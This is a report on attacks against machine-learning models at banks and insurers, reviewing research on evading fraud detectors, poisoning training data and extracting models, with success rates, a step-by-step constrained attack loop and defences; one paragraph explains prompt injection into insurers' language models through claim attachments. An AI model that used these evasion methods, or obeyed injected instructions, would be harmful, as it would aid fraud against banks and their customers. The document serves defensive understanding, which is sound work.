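# Evasion, data poisoning and model extraction in banking and insurance: which attacks on machine-learning models matter most

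## Machine-learning models in banks and insurers and three ways to attack them

Banks and insurers use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones, to make or prepare many routine decisions. Banks score card payments and transfers for signs of fraud and estimate how likely loan applicants are to default. Insurers predict how much a driver or a house will cost them in claims and use that prediction to set the premium. Other models help decide whether to pay a claim at once or send it to an investigator. Both banks and insurers use face matching to check that a new customer is the person on the identity document. Language models, the newest addition, answer customers' questions and, at insurers, extract figures from invoices and medical reports.

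Estimates of how widely banks and insurers use AI depend on what is counted. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used some form of AI. The figure is two years old, but the British government still relied on it in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* while the two regulators gathered newer data. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 58% of respondents had fraud detection at pilot stage or beyond, and 74% had AI-powered customer support. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 European insurers. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, though most had got no further than a proof of concept. These percentages count a pilot the same as a system that blocks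 payments all day, so they are a poor guide to how many decisions depend on models.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that most industrial AI is still predictive. In finance, predictive models mostly score one row of a table at a time, and these are the ones to understand first.

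### One payment, from input to retraining

In an invented example, a customer who normally sends about £80 at a time orders a £900 transfer to an account she has never paid before. The bank's fraud detector, which scores each payment and blocks or holds those that look fraudulent, has to act before the money leaves.

The raw input is an amount, a time, a payee and a device. From this and the account's history, the system computes features, the numbers given to the model. Some are aggregated features, which summarise a customer's past, such as her mean transfer over 30 days. Here the new payment is about 11 times that mean. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that aggregated features limit what an attacker can do, because they depend on the account owner's past behaviour, which a thief who takes over the account cannot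 change.

The model turns the features into a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank blocks, refuses or refers any case that scores above its decision threshold. Here the threshold is 0.90, so the bank holds the payment and calls the customer. Where to set the threshold is a business choice, because a lower one catches more fraud but also inconveniences more honest customers.

The customer then confirms the payment or denies knowledge of it, and the bank labels it "genuine" or "fraud" accordingly. Payments that scored below 0.90 get a weaker label, because the bank usually assumes they are genuine unless somebody complains. The bank later retrains the model on newer data, including payments the model itself has scored. Lunghi and colleagues treat retraining as unavoidable in fraud detection, because customers' habits keep changing and the detector has to keep up.

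Loans and insurance policies go through the same cycle more slowly. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The delay probably both hinders and helps an attacker who wants to corrupt the training data, because false cases take a long time to reach the model and the lender takes just as long to notice them.

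### Where each attack acts

The trained model *f* computes a score *f(x)* from the features *x* of a case. The bank blocks the payment when *f(x)* > *t*, where *t* is the threshold.

An evasion attack changes the input *x* but not the model *f*. The attacker looks for an altered input *x′* that still moves the money but scores below *t*. An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately alters so that a model gets it wrong. In image research, adversarial examples usually look almost identical to the originals, because the aim is to fool the model without a human noticing. Financial records have other constraints. Lunghi and colleagues give the example that a payment cannot have a negative amount. A loan applicant can overstate his income, which makes stated income an attacker-controlled feature, but he cannot edit the credit bureau's record of his defaults. Attacks in finance therefore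 require feasible adversarial examples, which are also valid records. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in network security, where methods borrowed from image research produced examples that could not occur in practice.

A poisoning attack changes *f*, by way of the data. Training searches for the model with the smallest total error on a set of labelled cases *D*:

*f* = argmin Σ loss(*y*, *f(x)*), summed over every case (*x*, *y*) in *D*,

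where *y* is the true label and "loss" measures how far the model's answer is from it. (In practice there is usually an extra penalty for complexity.) If an attacker slips records into *D* or alters the labels there, the bank's own perfectly honest procedure arrives at a different model. The damage also lasts. Every case after the next retraining goes through the altered model, including the cases of people who have nothing to do with the attacker.

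Model extraction copies the model *f*, leaving both *f* and the input the attacker cares about unchanged. The attacker submits many inputs, records the answers, and trains a surrogate model *g* on the pairs so that *g* behaves like *f*. An attacker with similar data can also build a rougher surrogate without any queries. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another attack. With *g* on his own computer, a fraudster can test many variants of a payment without the bank seeing them.

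### Older names and the attacker's goal

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) divides attacks first by influence. Causative attacks influence the training data, while exploratory attacks exploit mistakes that the finished model already makes. The paper describes both as games in which the defender first chooses a learning procedure. The attacker then chooses the cases on which the model will have to decide, perhaps after probing it with test queries, and in the causative game also shapes the training data. Causative attacks correspond to what is now called poisoning, and exploratory attacks cover evasion and the probing on which extraction relies.

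One hypothetical attack on spam filters applies fairly directly to banks. Before a campaign, a spammer sends harmless decoy messages that contain the same words as the planned spam in a different order. The filter retrains on them, learns to treat the words as harmless, and lets the campaign through. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the decoys before the campaign starts. A fraudster who tried this on a payment model would face the same timing problem and would also need the bank to label his decoys as genuine.

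Their second division is by what the attack breaks. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the model, such as a fraudulent transfer (a false negative). An availability attack makes the model reject something it should accept, such as an honest customer's card payment (a false positive). The third division separates attacks on one case from attacks on a broad class of cases. With two options in each division, there are eight types of attack.

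None of the eight is a breach of confidentiality. Barreno and colleagues discuss reverse engineering a classifier, but as a way to evade it. *SoK* (2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, lists model extraction as a kind of attack at run time, alongside attempts to force particular outputs. The NIST taxonomy puts extraction under "privacy" but notes that "confidentiality" is the more common term in cybersecurity. "Confidentiality" is the better word here because extraction leaks the firm's model and not necessarily any information about customers.

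The NIST edition of March 2025, for which Vassilev and colleagues have since posted only small corrections, agrees with the definitions above on most points but differs on two terms. NIST's "poisoning" is wider and includes direct tampering with the model's parameters or training code. "Availability" has also changed meaning, which can easily confuse readers who compare older and newer papers. If someone corrupts a lending model so that it refuses one group of applicants, Barreno and colleagues would call this an availability attack, since the errors are false positives. In NIST's scheme, availability poisoning typically degrades the model for everybody, and a change confined to chosen cases is an integrity violation, because the model now produces the answers that the attacker wanted.

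### What the attacker knows and can touch

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, architecture and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit cases and see the model's outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider one grey-box assumption important in finance, that the attacker knows which features the firm computes from the raw data. They also defend white-box experiments as worst-case tests. A high white-box success rate against a credit model shows how much damage an attacker with inside knowledge could do, but it is weak evidence of what an outsider with only online access could achieve.

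An attacker's capabilities are a separate matter and probably a more useful one for ranking threats. The NIST taxonomy lists six, and the table below matches each to the people who would usually have it at a bank or an insurer.

| Capability | Who would ordinarily have it | What it opens up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the inputs that the live model judges | Any customer, applicant or claimant, within the attacker-controlled features | Evasion |
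| Query access | Any customer, though often one slow case at a time and with only a yes or no in reply; business clients with a direct data connection may see scores | Extraction; black-box evasion |
| Control of training data | Staff and contractors who handle the data; customers only weakly, through cases that later enter retraining | Poisoning |
| Label limit (a restriction: the attacker cannot choose the labels) | Applies to most customers, because the firm decides what counts as fraud; false fraud reports are a partial way round it | A harder form of poisoning |
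| Control of the model's parameters | Developers and vendors | Direct tampering with the model |
| Control of source code | Developers, and the maintainers of software libraries they use | Altered training code or backdoors |

Customers have the first two capabilities by design. A bank cannot stop them from choosing the amount of a payment or finding out whether it went through.

### An early list for lenders and insurers

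Patrick Hall's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, applied these ideas to ordinary commercial models, with examples that included loans and premiums. It appeared in the spring of 2019 or shortly before, according to *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* (2019), a synopsis on the site of the software company H2O.ai. Hall had in mind traditional models, such as linear and tree-based ones trained on fixed data sets. Much of the academic security literature dealt with deep learning and other techniques that few practitioners he knew were using yet, so he drew on papers from the 1990s and early 2000s about spam, viruses and network intrusion as well as recent articles.

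He lists six attacks. The first is data poisoning, in which an insider edits labels so that the model learns to give large loans or low premiums to people like himself. The second, which he calls a watermark attack, hides a rule in the scoring code that reacts to an odd combination of values. Two more rely on surrogate models. One copies the model, and the other, membership inference, works out whether a given person was in the training data, which could expose a past bankruptcy. The last two are adversarial examples and impersonation. An adversarial example may be any strange mix of values that happens to score well, whereas an impersonator borrows the profile of a real type of customer whom the model favours. Both count as evasion in this report because they leave the model unchanged.

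The article is useful as a checklist but provides almost no evidence. Hall says its purpose is to "brainstorm" and disclaims any expertise in security. He attacks no model, reports no success rate and describes no incident at a lender or an insurer. The synopsis adds that many practitioners thought such attacks would probably happen sooner or later, but this opinion from 2019 covers all of the attacks together, so it doesn't help anyone decide which one to spend money defending against.

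### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

News stories about "AI fraud" tend to mix attacks on AI, which mislead or copy a model, with attacks that use AI as a tool. The victim of the second kind may well be a person, as when a criminal clones a manager's voice and calls the accounts department. Hardening the bank's models would not have helped in that case, because none of them made an error.

Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when several US states used it for unemployment claims. That figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. The methods included masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. Using a deepfake to fool a face matcher is an attack on AI with AI, but attackers can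 also fool one without AI. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an attachment to a claim, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. This works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The harm depends on what the model is allowed to do, and for now most insurers allow it little. Of the 957 uses in the EIOPA survey, only 84 were agents, systems that act with some independence, and most of those were at an early stage, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*. Customer-facing chatbots were mostly still in testing, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative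 AI Adoption*.

The three attacks do not include ordinary break-ins. A thief who steals the model file from a server gets a better copy than any surrogate, but NIST treats attacks on the platform as a matter for conventional cybersecurity.

### Likelihood, damage and access

Vassilev and colleagues measure risk by how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. For a bank or an insurer, these are how likely an attack is and how much it costs. Multiplying the two and summing over cases gives the expected loss. Technical ingenuity is not part of this measure, so a simple lie on an application form, which thousands of people can tell, may matter more than a sophisticated attack that requires a doctorate and a job in the data team.

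How likely an attack is depends largely on what the attacker can access, which also explains an apparent disagreement between sources. Hall puts data poisoning first on his list. Lunghi and colleagues largely dismiss it for payment fraud, because the training set is generally not online and even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough transactions to move the model. Their argument is convincing if the aim is to shift the whole model. With 100 million payments in training, poisoning just 0.1% would take 100,000 planted payments. The argument is less clearly right for a narrow target, since Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a single subgroup in which the number of poisoned records needs to scale only with the subgroup's size.

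But the two mostly consider different attackers. Lunghi and colleagues consider outsiders with stolen cards, who control little beyond their own payments, so evasion is their natural choice. Hall's poisoner already works at the lender. In the synopsis, that lender is small and disorganised, and the same person may edit the training data, build the model and deploy it, so the poisoner doesn't need to plant any payments.

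## Evading a bank's transaction fraud detector

A thief who has taken over a customer's bank account chooses the transfer, but he cannot directly set most of the fraud detector's inputs, which are aggregated features. Much of the research on evasion attacks was done in image recognition, where the attacker can change every pixel the model receives. Attacks designed for images therefore work poorly on payments, and researchers have had to look for other methods.

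### Raw transfers and aggregated features

Suppose a customer has made nine transfers totalling £720 in the past 30 days, an average of £80 each. A thief wants to move £900 to an account she has never paid. The table shows a few features the bank would compute for two ways of sending the money, alongside a record that an image-style attack might produce.

| Feature | One transfer of £900 | Third of three transfers of £300 | Record from an image-style attack |
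| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | £900 | £300 | £900 |
| Transfers today | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Transfers in 30 days | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Total over 30 days | £1,620 | £1,620 | £1,620 |
| Mean over 30 days | £162 | £135 | £400 |

An image-style attack works out whether raising each feature would raise or lower the fraud score, then shifts the features to lower it. Here it has raised the mean to £400, perhaps because £900 looks less odd from a customer who regularly sends large sums. But the ten transfers add up to £1,620, so their mean is £162, and no transfer could produce this record. The thief can raise the mean only by sending more money. After one transfer of *a* pounds the mean is (720 + *a*)/10, so he would have to send £3,280 to reach £400, and that amount is more suspicious. Splitting the money into three transfers makes each one smaller but triples the day's count.

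Let *r* be the raw transfer, *H* the customer's history and *A* the bank's procedure for computing features, so that *x* = *A*(*r*, *H*). An image-style attack looks for any *x′* whose score *f*(*x′*) is below the threshold *t*. The thief needs a transfer *r′* for which *f*(*A*(*r′*, *H*)) < *t*, and many values of *x′* cannot be produced by any transfer.

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a paper for the 2020 RAID security conference, Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested how well image-style attacks would work without this obstacle. They assumed an insider could insert finished feature records directly into the bank's system. Two of three standard algorithms fooled the target neural network in more than 98% of cases, and the third did so in 12%. The team then gave the same records to a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, trained on the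 same data. Only 9% to 16% evaded detection, even though the algorithms had made large changes to the features.

Five years later, some research still ignores this obstacle. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The data was a public set of 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92% to 56%. But to protect customers, the publishers of the data had replaced all the original features except time and amount with 28 abstract mixtures. In the paper's worked example, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53, the time moves by about two seconds, and each of the 28 mixtures shifts by 2.2 units. Nobody can tell from these changes which purchase a thief would have to make, or whether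 any real purchase would produce them.

The 56% is also odd because it stayed the same however much further Fok and colleagues moved the features. They suggest that very large changes may make the records unrealistic. But a logistic regression's score doesn't depend on whether a record is realistic, and a bigger step in the same direction should keep lowering it. The plateau probably comes from how the software computed the attack. The team also reports that the altered records mislead a random forest trained on the same data. *When AI Meets Wall Street (2026)*, a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, repeats the fall from 92% to 56% in its discussion of attacks that carry over between models. The result is better evidence that the model is sensitive to changes in its inputs than that a card thief could exploit it.

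### Screening transfers with an Oracle

Carminati and colleagues avoided this problem by searching among raw transfers. Their attacker trains a surrogate model, which they call the Oracle, on bank transactions from another source. He proposes a transfer, combines it with the victim's recent payments roughly as the bank would, and scores the result with the Oracle. He sends the transfer only if the Oracle doesn't classify it as fraud. Every candidate starts as a real transfer, so he never has to work backwards from an impossible record. He can freely vary only the amount and the timing, because the money has to go to an account that he or an accomplice controls.

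To use this method, the attacker needs a set of bank transactions for training, a view of the victim's recent payments and balance, and the ability to send money in the victim's name. Phishing or malware on the victim's device could provide the last two. The researchers consider the training data the hardest to get because banks guard it closely.

The researchers' own data came from one banking group. One set covered 53,243 customers and 548,833 transactions between January 2012 and August 2013, and the other covered 58,481 customers and 470,801 transactions between October 2014 and February 2015. The bank had removed known frauds from both, so the researchers worked with bank staff to create artificial ones, modelled on phishing and on malware that hijacks transfers. These made up about 1% of the data. The detectors were trained on transactions from October 2014 to January 2015, and the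 attacks took place in February 2015. The bank could check about 1% of its transactions by hand, so each detector flagged the 1% with the highest scores.

The attackers followed one of three strategies for each victim: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. Each attacker had one of four levels of knowledge. The ranges below show the share of submitted transfers that two of the detectors missed across the three strategies.

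| Level | What the attacker has | Missed by random forest | Missed by neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The older data set and one month of the victim's payments | 60–63% | 85–89% |
| Black-box with data | The bank's own training data, but not its features or algorithm | 57–59% | 87–89% |
| Grey-box | The bank's features, the older data set and one month of the victim's payments | 52–65% | 85–93% |
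| White-box | Everything, including the trained model | 100% | 100% |

Knowing the bank's training data or features barely helped the attacker. Against the random forest, the attacker with the bank's own training data did slightly worse than the one with old data. One reason is that even the "black-box" attacker has more than half a million transactions from the same bank and a month of the victim's history. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that they could test the attack only within one bank. An Oracle trained on another bank's customers might do much worse, in which case knowing the target bank's data or features would matter more than it did in these tests.

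The white-box figure is 100% by design, because the Oracle is an exact copy of the detector and any transfer it approves also passes the detector. With the random forest, however, the Oracle approved only 31% to 39% of the planned transfers, compared with 97% or more with logistic regression. In the strategy with five large transfers, the random forest never flagged the white-box attacker, but he stole slightly less than the black-box attacker, €7.7 million against €8.1 million.

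### Which detectors held up

The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the full results include lower rates, down to 45% in one case. The next table shows the black-box attacks on all six detectors, with the three strategies ordered from many small transfers to a few large ones. The second column gives the share of ordinary artificial frauds that each detector caught in validation, and the last column gives the share of victims for whom it detected the attack.

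| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Attack transfers missed | Attacks noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 96% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% |
| Hybrid with analyst feedback | 90% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% |
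| Banksealer | 12% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% |

The random forest resisted attacks best overall. The hybrid, which combines an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' decisions, did better against attacks that used many small transfers but missed most of those that used large ones. Carminati and colleagues conclude that a bank's choice of detector is crucial. The losses in the white-box tests support this conclusion, since the largest loss with the random forest was about a third of the largest with logistic regression.

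Part of the difference comes from how well the detectors worked before any attack. The logistic regression missed more than half of the frauds. Banksealer, which the bank was using, missed 88% in validation because the team kept the analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign countries as suspicious. In two of the three strategies, it caught a larger share of the attack transfers than of the ordinary frauds, so its results are very little evidence of how well it would resist a clever attacker.

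A model's performance on ordinary fraud doesn't fully explain how well it resists evasion. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, scored less than three percentage points below the random forest in validation but missed 80% or more of the attack transfers. The random forest didn't benefit from being unfamiliar to the attacker either, since the Oracles in the black-box and grey-box tests were also random forests. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. A bank that chose between these two models on validation scores alone wouldn't know that XGBoost is much easier to evade. Even the random forest missed about 60% of the screened transfers, compared with 4% of ordinary frauds.

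Two details make the results less alarming for banks. First, the attacker usually wants to make several transfers, and the bank needs to notice only one. With the random forest, at least 68% of the black-box attacks ended in detection, which Carminati and colleagues consider a strong deterrent. Second, the paper states that all three strategies have the same total at stake, but 1,600 transfers of €2,500 come to €4 million, while 1,600 transfers of €15,000 come to €24 million. The finding that attackers steal the most money with a few large transfers therefore partly reflects a total six times as large.

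### Customers who are easier to rob

Judging by these figures, the risk may differ between customers. With 20 small transfers planned, the Oracle approved about 12 per victim. If the random forest had missed each of these independently with a probability of 63%, about 0.4% of attacks would have gone unnoticed (0.63¹² ≈ 0.004), whereas 7% did. Some of those may be accounts for which the Oracle approved very few transfers, but the misses also seem to cluster on certain customers.

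Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, studied detector evasion using purchases made on an e-commerce platform between 2010 and 2012. They trained a surrogate detector on some customers' purchases, planted artificial frauds in those customers' histories, and recorded how much money the surrogate failed to protect. They then trained a second model to predict this loss from a customer's spending profile, and called the prediction the customer's "fraudability score". Finally, they attacked the 100 customers with the highest scores, this time against a different type of detector.

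Choosing victims this way helped a crude attacker most, in proportional terms. When the thief picked amounts and times at random, the target model missed 24% of frauds on randomly chosen customers and 38% on customers with high scores, and the average theft rose from €215 to €574. A more capable attacker, who used the surrogate to adjust each purchase, already got about 90% of frauds through and so had less to gain. His average theft rose 31%, from €2,747 to €3,602. The 54% in the abstract is for an attacker with data on all the customers in the experiment, which the platform would have but a thief would not.

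Customers with high scores tended to have larger average purchases, longer gaps between them and more variation in the amounts. This makes sense, because an unusual purchase is harder to spot when a customer's spending is irregular. The evidence on how much this matters at a bank is weaker. Doytshman and colleagues kept only customers with at least 30 purchases, about 1% of the platform's total, and tested the attack on anomaly detectors trained without labelled fraud. A bank's detector trained on years of confirmed cases would probably miss less fraud. Still, the fraudster needs surprisingly little data to rank customers, since records from 320 people gave most of the benefit in the experiment.

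### Fields nobody can edit, and people who check

Banks use people as well as models to check for fraud, so an altered record may have to get past both. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) tried to design an attack that accounted for both checks. Their detailed test used 1,000 German loan applications in place of fraud data and treated refused applications as frauds.

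Standard attack software failed completely at first because it stopped once a case's score fell below 0.5, but the model's decision threshold was 0.192. With the right threshold it succeeded every time, but one algorithm produced impossible values 87% of the time, such as a yes-or-no field that was neither. The team then forced all values to be legal, locked four fields that an applicant cannot alter, including age and credit history, and added a penalty for changing fields that a human reviewer would be likely to check. All the attacks still succeeded, and in one algorithm the penalty cut the number of changes to the fields likely to be checked from 592 to 214 across 82 applications.

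The 100% success rate depends on unlimited access to the model under attack. Cartella and colleagues also ran a test without that access, on an unidentified production system. They used a surrogate model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%). With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. The team also assumed that the attacker had the training data. Even so, this is one of the few results from a production system, and the drop from 100% to 13.6% is a reason to be cautious about laboratory success rates.

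### Adding transactions to a sequence

Some newer detectors process a customer's payments in order, much as a language model processes words, instead of relying on totals and averages the bank computes beforehand. This seems to give the attacker more freedom, because every extra payment becomes part of the input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a few added payments could change a model's output. Their models predicted customers' age groups (on two data sets), whether a customer would leave, and who would default on consumer credit, but none of these four tasks was fraud detection.

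An attacker can rarely insert a payment into last month's history, so the most realistic attacks only add transactions at the end. The model was most vulnerable on one of the age data sets, where two added transactions reduced accuracy from 66% to 12%. According to the paper's summary, about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time, but its tables show this with two added transactions only on that data set. On the credit data, six added transactions reduced accuracy from 86% to 44%, or to about 64% when the attacker's surrogate model and the target had different architectures.

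The size of the added payments made little difference. The models relied mostly on the merchant category, which records what kind of shop took the money, so an attacker could use small purchases. But each extra purchase would give the bank, and the cardholder reading the statement, another chance to notice the theft. Fursov and colleagues do not model this risk, and their results are only suggestive for a detector that blocks a card after the first suspicious payment.

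### Learning from blocked cards

The Oracle and the fraudability score both require access to the victim's past payments. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that this makes the attacks hard to repeat on a large scale. Someone who buys a stolen card number usually knows nothing about the owner's habits, and infecting the owner's phone or computer is far more work than copying a card. The attacker they model therefore starts without any transaction data and learns only from whether each payment goes through.

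A payment has some features the fraudster controls, such as the amount, some he knows but cannot change, such as the card's brand, and some he cannot see, such as averages over the owner's history. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, proposes values for the first group. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it blocks it, and the program gradually shifts towards values that work. Every test is a real fraud attempt that may lose the fraudster the use of a card, whereas an attacker in image research can send thousands of test queries before the real attack. The program therefore has to balance trying new values against repeating ones that have already worked.

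The most informative test used a simulator of cardholders and payment terminals, because its features kept their meaning. When the fraudster neither controlled nor saw the features based on the history of the card and the terminal, the results were as follows:

- Against a neural network, 80% of the first 300 frauds succeeded on average, and 97% of the first 4,000.
- Against a random forest, the averages were 24% and 28%.

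Both detectors had missed a little under 20% of ordinary frauds. So after 4,000 attempts, the attack had raised the random forest's miss rate by perhaps ten points and made the neural network almost useless. The random forest did worse on real card data. With a quarter of the features fixed and half of them hidden, it missed 46% of the first 300 frauds and 64% of the first 4,000. But this was the same public data set that Fok's team used, whose features are abstract mixtures, so Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which ones the fraudster controlled.

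The simulator also provides the best evidence on how much aggregated features protect a bank. For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler fraudster who copies the pattern of genuine payments. When he controlled every feature, 86% of his frauds got past the random forest. When he couldn't control the features based on card and terminal history, his best method got 26% through. Against the neural network, his success rate fell from 90% to 33%. The history features seem fairly effective against a fraudster who copies genuine payments, but whether they also stop one who learns by trial and error depends on the model.

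These numbers come from a simplified setting. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the payments were frauds, whereas Fok's card data had about 17 frauds in 10,000 payments. Their detection system had one model and one rule that rejected extreme values, and they did not retrain the model during the attack. If a thief needed hundreds of cards to learn a pattern, the bank might update its model before the thief finished. Results in this field depend heavily on such choices. *FraudBench (2026)*, a benchmark of robustness for financial risk models, also addresses this problem.

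The random forest held up better than the neural network against two quite different attacks, the Oracle and FRAUD-RLA, which were tested on different data. This is reasonable evidence for preferring tree-based models in payment fraud detection, although XGBoost did poorly against the Oracle, so not every tree-based model is a good choice.

### What banks can do, and where it stops working

A bank can easily keep its scores secret, which slows down an attacker who wants to see how close each attempt came to passing, but this would not have stopped the attacks above. An attacker using the Oracle doesn't query the bank's model before the first transfer, and FRAUD-RLA needs only to know whether a payment was accepted or blocked, which a bank cannot hide from the person who made it. Hiding the list of features or the training data seems to add little, at least if the attacker has older data from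 the same bank. Protecting the complete model matters more. In Carminati's tests, the random forest detected at least two-thirds of the attacks by outsiders but none of those by an attacker with an exact copy. An attacker without a copy might still approximate the model through queries, but each query to a payment model can get a card blocked.

Doytshman and colleagues recommend using several detectors, so that one can catch fraud that another misses. In Carminati's results for the black-box attack with 20 small transfers, the random forest missed 63% and the hybrid 54%. If their misses were independent, only 34% would get past both. With five large transfers the figure would be 52%, not much better than the random forest's 62% alone. Real misses probably overlap more than independent ones would, because customers with irregular spending are hard for any detector to protect. Using two detectors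 that each flag 1% of transactions can also create up to twice as many cases to review as using one.

Adversarial training, in which the bank adds adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data, worked against most of the attacks on transaction sequences. Fursov and colleagues found that about 15,000 such examples were usually enough to make a model robust to a particular attack. Their second defence, a separate model that looked for altered sequences, recognised at least 97% of those with transactions added at the end. However, they trained both defences on attacks they had generated themselves. Attacks that sampled plausible payments from a model of normal behaviour remained possible after adversarial training. When such an attack replaced payments within the history, which a thief can seldom do, the separate model was right only 42% to 66% of the time, where guessing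 would give 50%.

A hold, which delays a payment while the bank contacts the customer, can work even when the model is wrong, as long as something other than the model's score triggers it. In the Oracle experiment, the money always went to an account the victim had never paid before. A rule that held every first payment to a new account above a certain amount would have delayed the start of each attack if the limit were low enough. It would also delay legitimate payments, such as deposits to landlords and payments to builders, and none of these studies measured that disruption. A hold also depends on the bank reaching the real customer. In the scenarios that Carminati's team modelled, the thief has already stolen the customer's password and one-time code, so a message to the same infected phone may reach the thief instead. Calling a number the bank has had on file for years would be safer,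 though slower.

The bank could also limit stricter checks to the customers who need them most. Doytshman and colleagues suggest extra authentication, expert review or a lower decision threshold for customers with high fraudability scores. This makes better use of limited staff, but honest customers with irregular spending would have more payments blocked than anyone else. Regular retraining also helps, because a pattern that evades the detector this month may fail next month. However, unreported frauds can enter the new training data as genuine payments.

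Researchers disagree about how much an attacker needs to worry about human review. Cartella and colleagues worked hard to make altered records look normal to a person. Lunghi and colleagues argue that in card fraud this effort is mostly wasted, because investigators see only the few payments that the system has already marked as suspicious. Both can be right, because a loan officer may read every application, while a bank that handles thousands of payments an hour cannot check them all. The six transactions that Cartella's team got through never reached a reviewer. Staff could also check a random sample of accepted payments, but they would find little fraud. Carminati and colleagues put fraud at between 0.1% and 1% of transactions in banking data, so a reviewer would have to look at 100 to 1,000 payments to find each fraud, and more once the detector had removed the obvious ones.

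## False answers on loan and insurance applications

People who apply for a loan or an insurance policy supply part of the model's input themselves. A loan applicant can change his stated income by typing a different number, whereas a card thief can change aggregated features only by making payments. The applicant cannot change his credit-bureau record, and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) also lists his date of birth and the age of his account as fields he cannot change.

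False answers also have to agree with the true ones. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data. They point out that a slightly higher income may look normal by itself but raise suspicion if it doesn't fit the applicant's job or declared expenses.

### A constrained attack, step by step

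To find out how far false answers could mislead a model, researchers use programs that search for a better-scoring record while keeping it valid. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) published one called CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. It works on neural networks because it needs the gradient, which shows how the model's answer would change if each field changed slightly. The *FraudBench* team adapted it into the following loop.

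1. The program uses the gradient to propose a change Δ that makes the model's answer worse.
2. It multiplies Δ by a mask *m*, which is 1 for fields the applicant can alter and 0 for all others.
3. It applies the masked change, then pulls back any field that has moved more than a fixed budget ε from its original value.
4. It restores validity, for instance by recalculating a field that depends on others.
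5. It repeats these steps, ten times in FraudBench, and then checks whether the model's decision has changed.

If *x* is the original record and *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ the record after *k* rounds, one round is

*x*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(Proj(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *m* ⊙ Δ⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where ⊙ multiplies field by field and Π restores validity. Proj enforces the budget by replacing each value *vᵢ* with min(max(*vᵢ*, *xᵢ* − ε), *xᵢ* + ε).

The clearest example of restoring validity is a loan's monthly instalment, which follows from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *n*:

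instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of about $332. Suppose one round lowers the amount to $9,500 and, separately, the instalment to $325. These values are inconsistent, because a $9,500 loan on the same terms has an instalment of about $316. The program replaces the $325 with $316, so the next round starts from a valid record.

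FraudBench sets ε at 0.1 after rescaling the numeric fields, so each can move by a tenth of its standard deviation. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes about 396,000 loans from the same American lender, Lending Club, with a standard deviation in annual income of about $61,600. On that scale, the limit would allow an applicant to overstate his income by only about $6,200 and change the loan amount by about $840, though a real applicant could tell bigger lies.

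### What FraudBench measured

*FraudBench*, released in August 2026, tests how much an attack's result depends on when the constraints are applied. The team first ran the attack without constraints and discarded the invalid records afterward. They then ran it again, restoring validity in every round, and a third time with the mask added. Each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

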